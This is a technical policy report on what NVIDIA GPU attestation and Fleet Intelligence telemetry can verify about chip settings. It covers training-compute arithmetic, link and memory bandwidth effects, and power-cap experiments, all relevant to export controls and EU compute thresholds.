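The signed report contains more than the claims do. The H100 reports that Gu and colleagues intercepted begin with 64 records, followed by a block of metadata that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Each record contains a code for the measurement format, a size and a hash.

The verifier uses the metadata to find two reference files, one for the VBIOS and one for the driver, and checks that they do not both supply a value for the same record.

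The reference files label the records only as Measurement_1, Measurement_2 and so on. An outsider can check that record 20 has an approved value but can't tell whether it covers a fuse, a piece of firmware or a table of power limits. If one of the 64 records contains the H100's clock ceiling, only NVIDIA knows which one.

The working power limit is probably not among the records. If an administrator could set it to any whole number of watts from 300 to 700, the reference file would have to allow 401 hashes, one for each setting, or the GPU would fail attestation after a routine change. The same reasoning applies to a working clock that an administrator can adjust in small steps. Partitioning mode is harder to rule out, because a reference file could easily list a few permitted modes.

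Anyone with an H100 could test this by requesting a report, changing one setting, requesting a second report and comparing the 64 records. If the setting takes effect only at a reset, they would need to reset the GPU before the second request. A record that changed each time the setting did, and stayed the same otherwise, would almost certainly cover that setting. The test would not work for a ceiling in the VBIOS, because changing the ceiling means loading a different VBIOS, which would change other records too.

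### A memory repair that changed the measurements

An NVIDIA advisory gives a clue about what the records cover. Some Hopper GPUs develop faults in their HBM3, the stacked DRAM in the package. During the diagnostics that precede a return, NVIDIA's repair programs a fuse to permanently disable the faulty memory channel, so the owner does not have to return the GPU.

Repaired GPUs still worked normally, but some failed attestation. The fuse had changed their measurements, and drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognize the new values as legitimate. NVIDIA told customers to update the driver and said the failures did not mean the GPUs were compromised.

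The advisory shows that at least one hardware property set by fuses affects the signed report. NVIDIA may well measure the fuses that disable SMs in the same way, but the advisory covers only memory channels. If the report includes the SM fuses, an H100 already signs one of the three factors in the formula for peak performance, but as a hash that outsiders cannot interpret.

After the driver update, repaired and unrepaired GPUs both pass, so the pass or fail result no longer distinguishes them. NVIDIA does not say whether repaired GPUs have less memory bandwidth, and they may not if the design has spare channels. If repaired GPUs do have less, two GPUs with different bandwidths can get the same result. A verifier with the full reports could still notice that some records differed.

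The repair also shows that a fused parameter can change after a chip leaves the factory. This matters little for a rule that sets a maximum, because disabling a memory channel can only reduce the hardware available, so an upper bound signed before the repair is still true afterwards. A verifier would need to confirm that changing the chip's other fuses can also only reduce the hardware available, since a designer could use a fuse to enable a feature.

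### What the "driver" measurements leave out

A match with the driver reference file does not show that the driver is genuine. A developer discovered this by accident after modifying NVIDIA's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the host's operating system. The GPU's measurements still matched with the modified module loaded, as the developer described in the NVIDIA forum post *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

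A reply in the thread explained that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly." A forum reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation, but the developer's own test supports this one.

The kernel driver handles many of the settings a regulator might care about. It passes an administrator's clock and power commands to the chip and passes the chip's readings to monitoring software. An operator could modify the driver to report 400 W when the GPU was drawing 700 W. The GPU would still pass attestation, and the driver version in the claims would look normal.

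What a GPU's signed report covers affects where a manufacturer should put any restriction that a regulator wants to verify. Suppose the Commerce Department required a location check. If NVIDIA put the check in the kernel driver, an operator could remove it without changing the report. If NVIDIA put it in the firmware that the driver loads, removing it would require different firmware, and the GPU would measure the difference.

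The separate report from the host's processor can cover the kernel driver, as the developer concluded. That suits a customer who chooses the software in its own protected virtual machine. A regulator would find it harder to rely on this report, because the operator would have to run every workload inside a virtual machine the regulator had approved.

### Measurement types and two documented examples

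The H100 sends its measurements using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. SPDM lets a verifier request a numbered list of measurements from a device. Each measurement has a type code that indicates roughly what it covers.

| SPDM type | What it covers | What it could contribute to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Mutable firmware | Code that an update can replace | Identifies the code that enforces limits |
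| Hardware configuration | State fixed by fuses or wiring | Could cover disabled SMs or memory channels |
| Firmware configuration | Settings that the firmware uses | Could cover clock and power ceilings |
| Device mode | Debug and other special modes | Shows whether someone might bypass the limits |
| Firmware version number | The version, with a separate type for the security version | Shows whether the firmware is old |

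The type code also indicates whether the value is a hash or raw data. A verifier needs raw data to check that a number falls below a limit. A GPU could therefore sign "maximum clock: 2,100 MHz" within the existing standard, and a verifier could read it without consulting a reference file. Under SPDM, the manufacturer chooses which measurements to include.

NVIDIA has published the kind of explanation that is missing for the H100's records, but for a different product. ConnectX adapters are the network cards that link servers in a data center. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* has a table that describes every record in the adapter's report, gives its type and size, and notes whether the public reference file includes a value for it. The records include:

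- hashes of two pieces of firmware
- hashes of four separate firmware configurations, two belonging to NVIDIA and two to the company that built the equipment
- two hashes of the hardware configuration, one of them specific to the individual adapter
- firmware versions and device identifiers as raw data
- the status of debug tokens, which are permissions that unlock debugging or special firmware

The table also shows that an outsider who had only the type codes in an H100 report, without documentation, would misread several records. SPDM has separate types for version numbers and for debug modes, but NVIDIA labels both kinds of record as raw firmware configuration, and it labels device identifiers as raw mutable firmware.

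Debug status is the most interesting record for governance. For each of three kinds of token, the adapter signs one bit for whether the token is in use now and another for whether anyone has applied it since the last reset. If someone applied a token and removed it just before an attestation request, the second bit would still be set. In the reference file, all of these bits are clear, so the verifier would see a mismatch. A GPU could similarly sign its highest clock or power limit since the last reset alongside the current value. An operator could erase this history by resetting the device, so the time of the last reset would also be useful to a verifier.

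Another useful record contains the minimum security version that the adapter will accept for each of three pieces of firmware. This shows how far back an operator could roll the firmware, which the version now running does not show. A regulator that had required a new safeguard in firmware could use the record to check that nobody could return to an older signed version that lacks the safeguard.

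The debug field was reserved in version 1.1.0 of the ConnectX-8 list and had its present meaning by version 1.2.0. NVIDIA added the minimum versions in 1.3.0. It apparently extended the signed report of an existing product by updating its firmware. If GPUs work similarly, NVIDIA could add a readable clock ceiling to chips it has already sold.

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* covers the next adapter and has a nearly identical table. The ConnectX-8 reference file includes a value for the general hardware-configuration hash, but the ConnectX-9 file does not. The newer adapter still signs the hash, so a verifier could save it and watch for changes, but could not tell from the file whether the first value was acceptable. Neither file has a value for the hash specific to the individual adapter, presumably because that hash differs from one adapter to the next.

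Neither table has a record for link speed or the number of active ports. One of the configuration hashes may cover them, but even this relatively thorough documentation would not let a verifier read a cluster's network bandwidth.

### AMD, Intel and Google

A readable clock ceiling would help most on AMD's MI325X, which is just below the January 2026 TPP limit. But AMD does not appear to publish a list of signed claims for its accelerators comparable to NVIDIA's, so an export official who wanted a signed ceiling would have to ask AMD whether the chip can sign one.

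Google builds its TPUs mainly for its own data centers, and there seems to be no public list of the settings a TPU signs. Google runs both the machines and the verifier, so a regulator would need its cooperation even to learn what the attestation report covered.

Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, can check an NVIDIA GPU and its host together. It collects evidence from the protected virtual machine and the GPU driver. Intel verifies the processor's evidence itself but sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's online service, so the result is not an independent check of the GPU. It is also not evidence of what Intel's own accelerators sign.

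### Fleet Intelligence and unsigned telemetry

Data-center operators already collect many of the readings that are missing from the signed report. NVIDIA's service for collecting them, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

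NVIDIA's requirement concerns chip smuggling rather than operating parameters. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool verifies which chips a company has and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department. NVIDIA said the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that the company will also check customers' sites after delivery. NVIDIA had earlier presented the tool as optional and said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. The company has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties will apply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

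The service relies on an agent, a small open-source program that an operator installs on each server. The agent reads data from the server without changing any settings and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* divides the data into server metadata, which the agent collects once or when it changes, and recurring telemetry. Most of the telemetry comes from NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager, a monitoring program that runs on the same server.

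The agent obtains signed evidence by a separate route. It requests measurements from the GPU, which signs them with its own key. The agent then forwards them to the Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. These checks run daily or on demand. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the user interface also separates the two kinds of data, with the integrity check result on a machine's Status tab and graphs of utilization, temperature and power on its Telemetry tab.

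| Reading in Fleet Intelligence | Does the chip sign it? |
|---|---|
| Identity and measurements, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Yes |
| Identity and inventory data, on Hopper | No |
| Versions of the host's operating system and agent | No |
| Utilization, temperature and power | No indication that it does |
| Location | Undisclosed |

The second row shows the largest gap for export enforcement. Fleet Intelligence collects telemetry from Hopper GPUs but does not support attestation on them, even though an H100 can sign a report. Its Hopper inventory therefore depends on software running on the operator's own servers. A neocloud that installed 1,000 H200s and sold 100 of them could, in principle, alter that software so that it still listed all 1,000. With signed reports, it would also need a signed response to a fresh challenge from each missing chip. NVIDIA could probably close this gap without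 new hardware, because its attestation software already works on Hopper.

Telemetry is unsigned on the newer chips as well. NVIDIA says the GPU signs its measurements, but does not say it signs power, temperature or utilization readings. Because the agent is open source, an operator can verify what NVIDIA collects, but a dishonest operator can also modify the code. The operator could instead alter the kernel driver that supplies the agent's data, and the GPU's signed report would not reveal the change.

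Unsigned readings can still be useful if an auditor can check them against another measurement. Suppose an operator with 1,000 H100s reported an average of 200 W per chip while secretly training a model at 700 W per chip. The reports would add up to 200 kW, but the chips would draw 700 kW, and the building's electricity meter would register the extra 500 kW. Small discrepancies would be harder to interpret because cooling and other equipment also use power.

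Before the service's release, TRT World reported that NVIDIA planned to estimate a chip's position from communication delays with its own servers, using the confidential-computing features of its recent GPUs. A delay gives a maximum distance. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a device that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. An operator can make the device seem farther away but not closer. The check locates the GPU only if the GPU itself signs the reply to a fresh challenge, and NVIDIA has not made public whether it does. If the agent replies on its own, the check locates the server running the agent. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has given neither a start date for the requirement nor the exact method of checking location.

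NVIDIA's integrity check covers only what the GPU measures. A chip running at half its clock speed would presumably pass, and would pass again after the operator restored full speed. An auditor could easily misread NVIDIA's statement that the check ensures every GPU has a "known-good configuration" as covering clocks and power. Commerce Department auditors could learn more by asking for the signed reports themselves. They could then compare reports from different dates to see whether any record had changed between two passes, such as when a repair disabled a memory channel or an operator loaded a different approved VBIOS.

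## Calculating what a setting says about training capacity

Signed reports don't include speed settings in a readable form. How much this matters depends on how far each setting changes the amount of training an operator could do, which we can mostly work out with simple arithmetic.

### The training-compute formula

Several rules on AI models count the arithmetic operations that go into training a model, a quantity called training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) gives a formula for estimating the total from the hardware:

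**training compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilization × time**

The peak rate is the peak performance of one chip and depends on its arithmetic units, operations per cycle and clock speed. Utilization is the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 20% to 60% for language models. Meta reported 38% to 43% when training Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), so the examples below assume 40%.

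The Commission also accepts the estimate 6 × parameters × tokens, which requires no information about chips. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments in the training text. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out the corrections takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. If a developer's hardware estimate were far below this figure, an inspector would have reason to look for chips or training time left out of it.

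Each parameter a chip might sign affects a different factor in the hardware formula.

| Parameter | Factor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Active arithmetic units, usually set by fuses | Peak rate | Caps it in proportion |
| Clock ceiling | Peak rate | Scales it in proportion |
| Power limit | Peak rate | Lowers it indirectly, by forcing the clock down |
| Memory bandwidth | Utilization | Depends on the program |
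| Link speed | Utilization | Depends on the model, the cluster and the software |
| Chip identity | Number of chips | Lets a verifier count the chips that respond |
| Firmware version | None by itself | Identifies the code that enforces the ceilings |

A power limit is a poor substitute for a clock ceiling because how much it slows the chip depends on the program. Chips also draw a lot of power while they wait for data. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt et al., 2024) reports that when a training cluster was expanded from 128 to 2,048 H100s, each chip did 37% less work but its power draw fell only from 658 W to 620 W. An estimate of the larger cluster's operations from its power draw, using the smaller cluster's ratio of operations to power, would be about 50% too high.

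### A cluster of 1,024 chips

Suppose an operator has 1,024 H100s, each with a peak of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and achieves 40% utilization. Together they perform

1,024 × 989.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 4.05 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

and reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 24.7 million seconds, or 286 days. Changing one or two factors gives the following times.

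| Cluster | Days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|
| 1,024 chips, 40% utilization | 286 |
| The same, with the clock halved | 571 |
| Clock halved, but 2,048 chips | 286 |
| 1,024 chips at full clock, 20% utilization | 571 |
| 1,024 chips at full clock, 60% utilization | 190 |
| 16,384 chips at full clock, 40% utilization | 18 |

The last row uses the number of H100s that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, according to Erben and colleagues.

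Halving the clock speed doubles the training time unless the operator also doubles the number of chips. A signed report that every chip has a low clock ceiling therefore bounds the total compute only if the verifier also knows how many chips there are and how long they ran. Chips can sign their identities, which helps with counting, but an operator might show the verifier only some of them. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting. Even if every signature were valid, an operator who owned 2,048 chips and presented 1,024 would have twice the capacity implied by the reports.

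A lower clock would be a bigger obstacle for an operator who could not buy more chips. Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, who think runs longer than a year are unlikely. A developer limited to 1,024 chips might accept a run of 286 days but not one of 571. Export controls could put a developer in that position, but only if they also limited the number of chips.

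Rules can also apply to the number of chips and their peak rate together, without including time. The revoked US executive order set reporting requirements for cloud providers with clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and 100 Gbit/s of networking (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Reaching that rate would take about 101,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, a cluster at the threshold could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days.

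### How link speed affects a training step

Links have no effect on the peak rate, but a chip that is waiting for data from other chips does no arithmetic. The following example estimates the loss for the same 1,024 chips. It assumes that:

- the model has 8 billion parameters and is dense, meaning it uses all of them for every token
- each chip has a full copy of the parameters and processes a different share of the text, an arrangement called data parallelism
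- the chips process 4 million tokens between them in each step, at 40% of peak when they are not waiting for links
- after each step they combine their gradients, the corrections each chip has calculated for the parameters, as 16-bit numbers
- the links run at their full rated speed.

A step takes 6 × 8 billion × 4 million = 1.92 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which the cluster performs in 0.47 seconds.

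The gradients occupy 16 GB, at two bytes per parameter. In a ring exchange, each chip sends pieces of its gradients to the next chip, which adds its own values and passes them on. Once the sums are complete, the summed pieces travel around the ring again so that every chip receives them. Each chip sends almost 16 GB per circuit, or about 32 GB in total.

| Link speed, one direction | Time for the exchange | Step with full overlap | Step with no overlap |
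|---|---|---|---|
| 450 GB/s | 0.07 s | 0.47 s | 0.54 s |
| 200 GB/s | 0.16 s | 0.47 s | 0.63 s |
| 50 GB/s | 0.64 s | 0.64 s | 1.11 s |

The first speed is half of the H100's two-way NVLink rate of 900 GB/s. It is hypothetical for a cluster this large, because NVLink normally connects only the eight H100s in one server. The middle speed is an assumption, equivalent to capping a chip's links at 400 GB/s in total. The last speed is one chip's share of the server's network connection. *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives that connection as 400 GB/s for eight chips.

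Overlap means communicating and calculating at the same time. A chip calculates its gradients layer by layer, so it can send those for one layer while it works on the next. The step takes as long as the slower activity if the overlap is perfect, and the sum of the two if there is none. Full overlap is somewhat optimistic at 50 GB/s, because the chip spends the first third of the step making predictions and has no gradients to send yet. Unless the software postpones part of the exchange until the next step, 0.80 seconds is a more realistic minimum.

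For this model, cutting link bandwidth from 450 to 200 GB/s doesn't slow training if communication fully overlaps with computation, and slows it by 16% if there is no overlap. The 2022 export rule set its link threshold at 600 GB/s for both directions combined, or 300 GB/s each way. A chip just below that threshold would have completed the exchange in 0.11 seconds and trained this model at practically full speed.

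Software can reduce the amount of data sent over the slowest links. If the eight chips in each server first combine their gradients over NVLink, each chip sends only an eighth as much over the network. The network transfer then takes about 0.08 seconds instead of 0.64, and the whole exchange takes about 0.14 seconds. A verifier who took 50 GB/s from a signed report and assumed a simple ring would overestimate the exchange time by a factor of more than four.

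The chips could also exchange gradients less often. The optimizers in *DES-LOC* (2025) are designed to need less communication. If the chips in this example exchanged 32 GB once every 100 steps, they would have 47 seconds to do it, and a 0.7 GB/s link would be fast enough. The model might learn less from each step. Still, O'Gara and colleagues warn that progress in decentralized training could undermine limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips.

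Clock and link settings also interact. With 50 GB/s links and full overlap, halving the clock lengthens the step from 0.64 to 0.95 seconds, an increase of 48% instead of 100%, because the chips were already spending part of each step waiting on the links.

### Models too large for one chip

Fast links matter more when a model has to be split across chips. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they occupy 810 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so holding them takes at least 11 chips. Training needs several times more memory because it also has to store gradients and other data.

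Tensor parallelism splits a model by having several chips share each matrix multiplication. Each chip produces a partial result, and the chips must add these together before the next layer can begin, so the communication is hard to overlap with arithmetic.

The textbook's chapter on the subject, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, analyzes two chips that share one multiplication of 16-bit matrices. The arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only if

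**matrix width > 2 × peak rate ÷ link speed**

where the width is the dimension that the chips divide between them. For H100s, the matrix would have to be wider than about 4,400 at 450 GB/s, 9,900 at 200 GB/s and 39,600 at 50 GB/s. With a width of 8,192, the exchange would take roughly half as long as the arithmetic at the highest speed, 1.2 times as long at the middle one and 4.8 times as long at the lowest.

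A developer using tensor parallelism cannot compensate for slow links by processing more tokens in each step, because the amount of data the chips exchange grows along with the arithmetic. Larger steps do help a developer training a small model with data parallelism, since the chips send the same 32 GB however many tokens they have processed.

Pipeline parallelism is another way around this. Each chip or group of chips handles different layers and sends only its final results to the next group. This involves much less traffic, but Fernandez and colleagues note that chips sit idle while they wait for work from earlier stages. Developers often combine the methods, using tensor parallelism inside a server, where NVLink is available, and the others between servers. For large models, the number of chips that NVLink connects can therefore matter as much as its speed. NVLink connects eight chips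 in an H100 server but 72 in one of NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, and a link speed signed by a single chip would not show this difference.

### The roofline model

Memory bandwidth limits a chip in much the same way as link speed. The roofline model, a standard tool for estimating performance, expresses the limit as

**attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)**

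Operations per byte, also called arithmetic intensity, is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. An H100 has a peak of 989.5 trillion operations per second and memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so a program reaches both limits at about 295 operations per byte. Programs above that level are compute-bound, and a faster clock speeds them up. Programs below it are memory-bound and spend some of their time waiting for data.

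Training is mostly compute-bound because a chip reads each set of parameters once and uses it for many tokens. In the example above, each chip processes about 3,900 tokens per step. Multiplying them by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of parameters takes about 1,340 operations per byte, well above 295. Halving the arithmetic rate would therefore roughly double the training time, unless links were already the bottleneck.

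Text generation is very different. A model writes one token at a time and has to read all its parameters for each one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this at one or two operations per byte. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one H100:

- reading 16 GB of parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds
- the arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds.

Halving the chip's arithmetic rate would raise the second figure to 0.032 milliseconds, an increase no user would notice, but halving the memory bandwidth would halve generation speed. A chip with reduced arithmetic performance, such as the H20, therefore loses more of its value for training than for generating text.

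The contrast is weaker for a busy commercial service. Its servers generate text for many users together and read the parameters once for all of them. Above a certain number of users, multiplying by the parameters becomes compute-bound, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). Attention, the part of the model that refers back to earlier text, stays memory-bound because each user's text is different. Reading a long prompt is also usually compute-bound, since the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once. A cut in arithmetic rate would slow the compute-bound parts of the service.

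Some kinds of training also involve a lot of generation, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from their scores. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that writing the answers took nearly 70% of the total time on average. If writing the answers were entirely memory-bound and the rest entirely compute-bound, halving the arithmetic rate would increase the total time by about 30%, while halving the memory bandwidth would increase it by about 70%. If developers spend a growing share of their time on reinforcement learning, limits on arithmetic will become somewhat less effective and limits on memory bandwidth somewhat more effective.

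### Upper bounds and momentary values

A verifier often wants to rule something out, for example that a cluster performed more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That requires an upper bound on every factor in the training-compute formula. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so the verifier can use that figure instead of the operator's estimate. At 100%, 1,024 H100s would need 114 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the verifier knew that the operator had only those chips and had used them for only 90 days, it could conclude that the total was at most 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> 16-bit operations.

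This bound fails if the operator trained with 8-bit numbers. The European Commission counts operations equally whatever their precision, so the H100's doubled 8-bit rate raises the 90-day maximum to 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the cluster could reach the threshold in 57 days. TPP is the same in both formats, so a verifier would have to divide it by the shortest bit length the chip supports for training to get a safe bound on operations.

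The advertised peak may also be slightly too low to serve as a bound. It corresponds to a clock of about 1,830 MHz, but How To Scale Your Model lists a top clock of 1,980 MHz for the H100. If the tensor cores could run at that speed, the peak would be 1,070 trillion operations per second and the minimum time would be 106 days instead of 114. A signed ceiling for tensor-core work would remove this uncertainty.

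A count of active units can put an upper bound on training capacity if nobody can reactivate the disabled ones. A clock ceiling can too, for as long as the firmware that enforces it stays in place. The current clock, power limit and link speed describe only the moment when the chip read them, so they put no upper bound on a 90-day run.

Momentary values can still disprove a claim. One trustworthy reading of 1,900 MHz is enough to rule out a ceiling of 1,800 MHz, but even a thousand readings below 1,800 MHz would not prove that the chip has that ceiling.

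A signed cycle count would replace both the clock and the time in the calculation. The upper bound for one chip becomes

**operations ≤ active units × operations per unit per cycle × cycles counted**

An H100 with 132 SMs can do at most 540,672 16-bit operations per cycle. Multiplying that by the number of cycles run gives an upper bound on the chip's total operations. A cycle counter would record 1.42 × 10<sup>16</sup> cycles over 90 days at 1,830 MHz. Halving the clock speed would halve both the count and the bound, so an operator who had run the chips slowly could use the count to prove it. Ansari notes that H100s already have performance counters, but they are intended for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. Ansari classifies secure on-chip metering of operations as still needing research and development.

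## Experiments with power, clocks, partitions and links

The formulas above treat clock speed, power and link speed as separate factors, but on a real chip they affect each other, and their effect on training depends on the program. Several groups have changed these settings on recent accelerators and measured the results, mostly to save electricity. Their measurements confirm that a power limit is a poor substitute for a clock ceiling.

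### Language-model training under power caps

The largest set of experiments comes from Emerald AI, which works on making data centers' power use flexible. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 training runs on H200s with power caps from 200 W to the chip's full 700 W. The runs trained four open models with 21 to 71 billion parameters on 8, 16 or 32 chips. Some runs were pre-training, which teaches a model from general text, and others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The runs covered 25 combinations of model, task and configuration, and only the cap changed within each combination.

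For each combination, Colangelo and colleagues divided the percentage fall in power by the percentage fall in throughput (tokens per second) and averaged the result over the caps. A value of 1 means that power and throughput fell by the same percentage. The 25 values ranged from 1.10 to 2.67.

| Training job | Median ratio | Throughput lost for a 10% cut in power |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models | 1.27 | About 8% |
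| Mixture-of-experts, pre-training | 1.43 | About 7% |
| Mixture-of-experts, fine-tuning | 2.10 | About 5% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The middle row may not be a distinct group, because the statistical tests could not distinguish it from the other two. A smaller set of runs on H100s showed a similar pattern.

*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from the Erlangen National High Performance Computing Center in Germany, reports how fast three kinds of chip continued the pre-training of Llama 3 8B. The test used four chips in one server.

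| Power limit per chip | H100 | H200 | AMD MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (700 W, or 750 W for the MI300X) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 400 W | 82% | 65% | 78% |
| 200 W | 32% | 26% | Chip exceeded the limit |

The percentages are each chip's throughput relative to its own maximum. *AI Application Benchmarking* gives 30,271 tokens per second "per GPU" for the H100 at 700 W, but this is probably the total for all four chips, which would not change the percentages. At six operations per parameter per token, that throughput on one chip would require 1.45 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, well above the chip's 16-bit peak of 0.99 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Divided among four chips, it would put utilization at a normal 37%.

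With a 400 W power limit, the H100s used about 30% less energy per token than with a 700 W limit, assuming they drew the full limit both times. Among the limits tested, 400 W was the most efficient for pre-training on the H100 and 500 W on the H200.

The two NVIDIA chips have the same advertised arithmetic rate, but the H100s were 12% faster than the H200s at a 400 W limit and 11% slower at 700 W. A second study from the Erlangen center, *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026), helps explain this. It ran simple benchmarks on 16 chips of each type, 50 times per chip at each power cap. In a benchmark that mostly moves data, the H200's faster memory drew up to about 220 W, compared with 125 W for the H100's. (These H100s have slower memory than the standard SXM version.) The memory and the arithmetic units share one power budget, so a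 low cap leaves very little power for the H200's arithmetic units, whose clock fell as low as 345 MHz in the same benchmark.

### Why throughput usually falls less than power

The main reason is that a slower chip can also run at a lower voltage. *Kareus* (Wu, Chung and Chowdhury, 2026) divides a GPU's power into static power, which the GPU draws whenever it is on, and dynamic power, which comes from doing work. Dynamic power is proportional to the clock frequency and to the square of the voltage. Voltage falls with frequency, so dynamic power changes roughly with the cube of the frequency.

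When Wu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 16 A100s, static power accounted for about 20% of the energy. If the same split held on another chip, lowering its clock by 20% would leave

0.8 × 0.8<sup>3</sup> + 0.2 ≈ 0.61

of its original power. A 39% cut in power would therefore cost at most 20% of the throughput.

The loss is often smaller than that because a power cap slows only part of the chip. Colangelo and colleagues found that the H200 responds to a cap by lowering the clock of its SMs and leaving the memory clock almost unchanged. A lower SM clock also leaves link bandwidth largely unchanged, so a program loses little if it spends much of its time waiting for memory or for other chips. Mixture-of-experts models probably tolerated caps better than dense models because they kept the memory busier.

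Some programs draw too little power to reach the cap. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports tests of text generation on a GPU rated at 700 W. The GPU drew only 150 to 215 W, so caps between 280 and 700 W never took effect, and throughput varied by less than 2%. With large batches and long outputs, though, some models drew close to 700 W, and the 280 W cap cut their throughput by up to 44%.

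At very low caps, speed falls by a larger share than the power limit. Static and memory power make up most of the power used, so the clock has to fall a long way to save the last few watts. At 200 W, which is 29% of its full power limit, the H200 trained at 26% of its full speed. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports a sharper drop in text generation speed on NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with a 600 W limit. Speed was the same at 400, 500 and 600 W, but fell by a factor of 3.1 at 300 W.

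### Estimating computation from power

If a verifier learns that an operator has lowered the power limit on its H100s from 700 W to 400 W, and assumes that computation fell in proportion, it would estimate 57% of full speed. In the Llama 3 test the actual speed was 82%, so the operator would do 44% more training than the verifier expected. For the H200 the error would be 14%. For text generation that draws 200 W under either limit, the verifier would predict a large slowdown when there was none.

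Metering the actual power solves only part of the problem, as the training of Apertus shows. Apertus is an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained at the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS on Grace Hopper modules, which combine a Hopper GPU with a processor. *Apertus* (2025) puts its training compute at 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and estimates that a 90-day run on 4,096 modules would use about 5 GWh, assuming each module draws 560 W under a 660 W limit. An inspector who knew only the 5 GWh might convert it into operations using the H100 figures from the Llama 3 test.

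| Conversion rate taken from | Operations per joule | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at 700 W | 5.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 9.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| H100 at 400 W | 7.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Both estimates are too high. The larger one is double the developers' own count and would wrongly put Apertus above the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. The gap is partly because the energy estimate includes overheads and a module's power includes its processor. An inspector with an electricity meter would face the same complications.

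Other things change the conversion rate without any change in settings:

- **Software.** A new version of a common method for dividing a model among chips raised the average GPU clock by about 25% at the same power, according to *Chopper* (2025).
- **The numbers being multiplied.** Ujeniya and colleagues saw power differ by up to 100 W depending on whether a benchmark's data were random or constant.
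- **How well the program suits the chip.** Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, trained an image-recognition network on eight B200s and then on eight B300s, a newer version of the same generation. Each B300 drew 13% less power but processed 66% fewer images, probably because NVIDIA's software was not yet tuned for it or because the chip kept waiting for the processor to start new work.

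A verifier might try to correct for the type of program by predicting the power ratio from readings of memory activity. Colangelo and colleagues tried to predict their ratio this way. Their best simple model explained about half of the variation for a job left out of the fitting data, but only a quarter when the job's whole category was left out. Operators may find such predictions useful for deciding which jobs to slow down. They would be less useful to a verifier, because the readings are unsigned and an operator could change the program to get the prediction it wanted.

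A power limit could still give an upper bound on computation if the verifier multiplied it by the highest number of operations per joule that any program could achieve. Someone would have to keep revising that number as software improved. The chip would also have to stay within its limit, and some chips do not. The MI300X exceeded its limit whenever the limit was set below 400 W, and an H200 with a 200 W limit drew about 250 W while running the memory benchmark.

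None of the capped training jobs used more than 32 chips, so it is hard to tell whether a cap would slow a frontier run more or less than it slowed them. Fernandez and colleagues found that chips spent more time waiting for the network as their cluster grew to 2,048 H100s, and a lower clock loses no time while a chip is waiting. But chips of the same model perform differently under the same cap, and in most large runs every chip has to wait for the slowest. The slowest of 16,000 chips will usually be further from the average than the slowest of 32. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case, in which a power failure in one server made its GPUs run more than four times slower and disrupted the whole training job.

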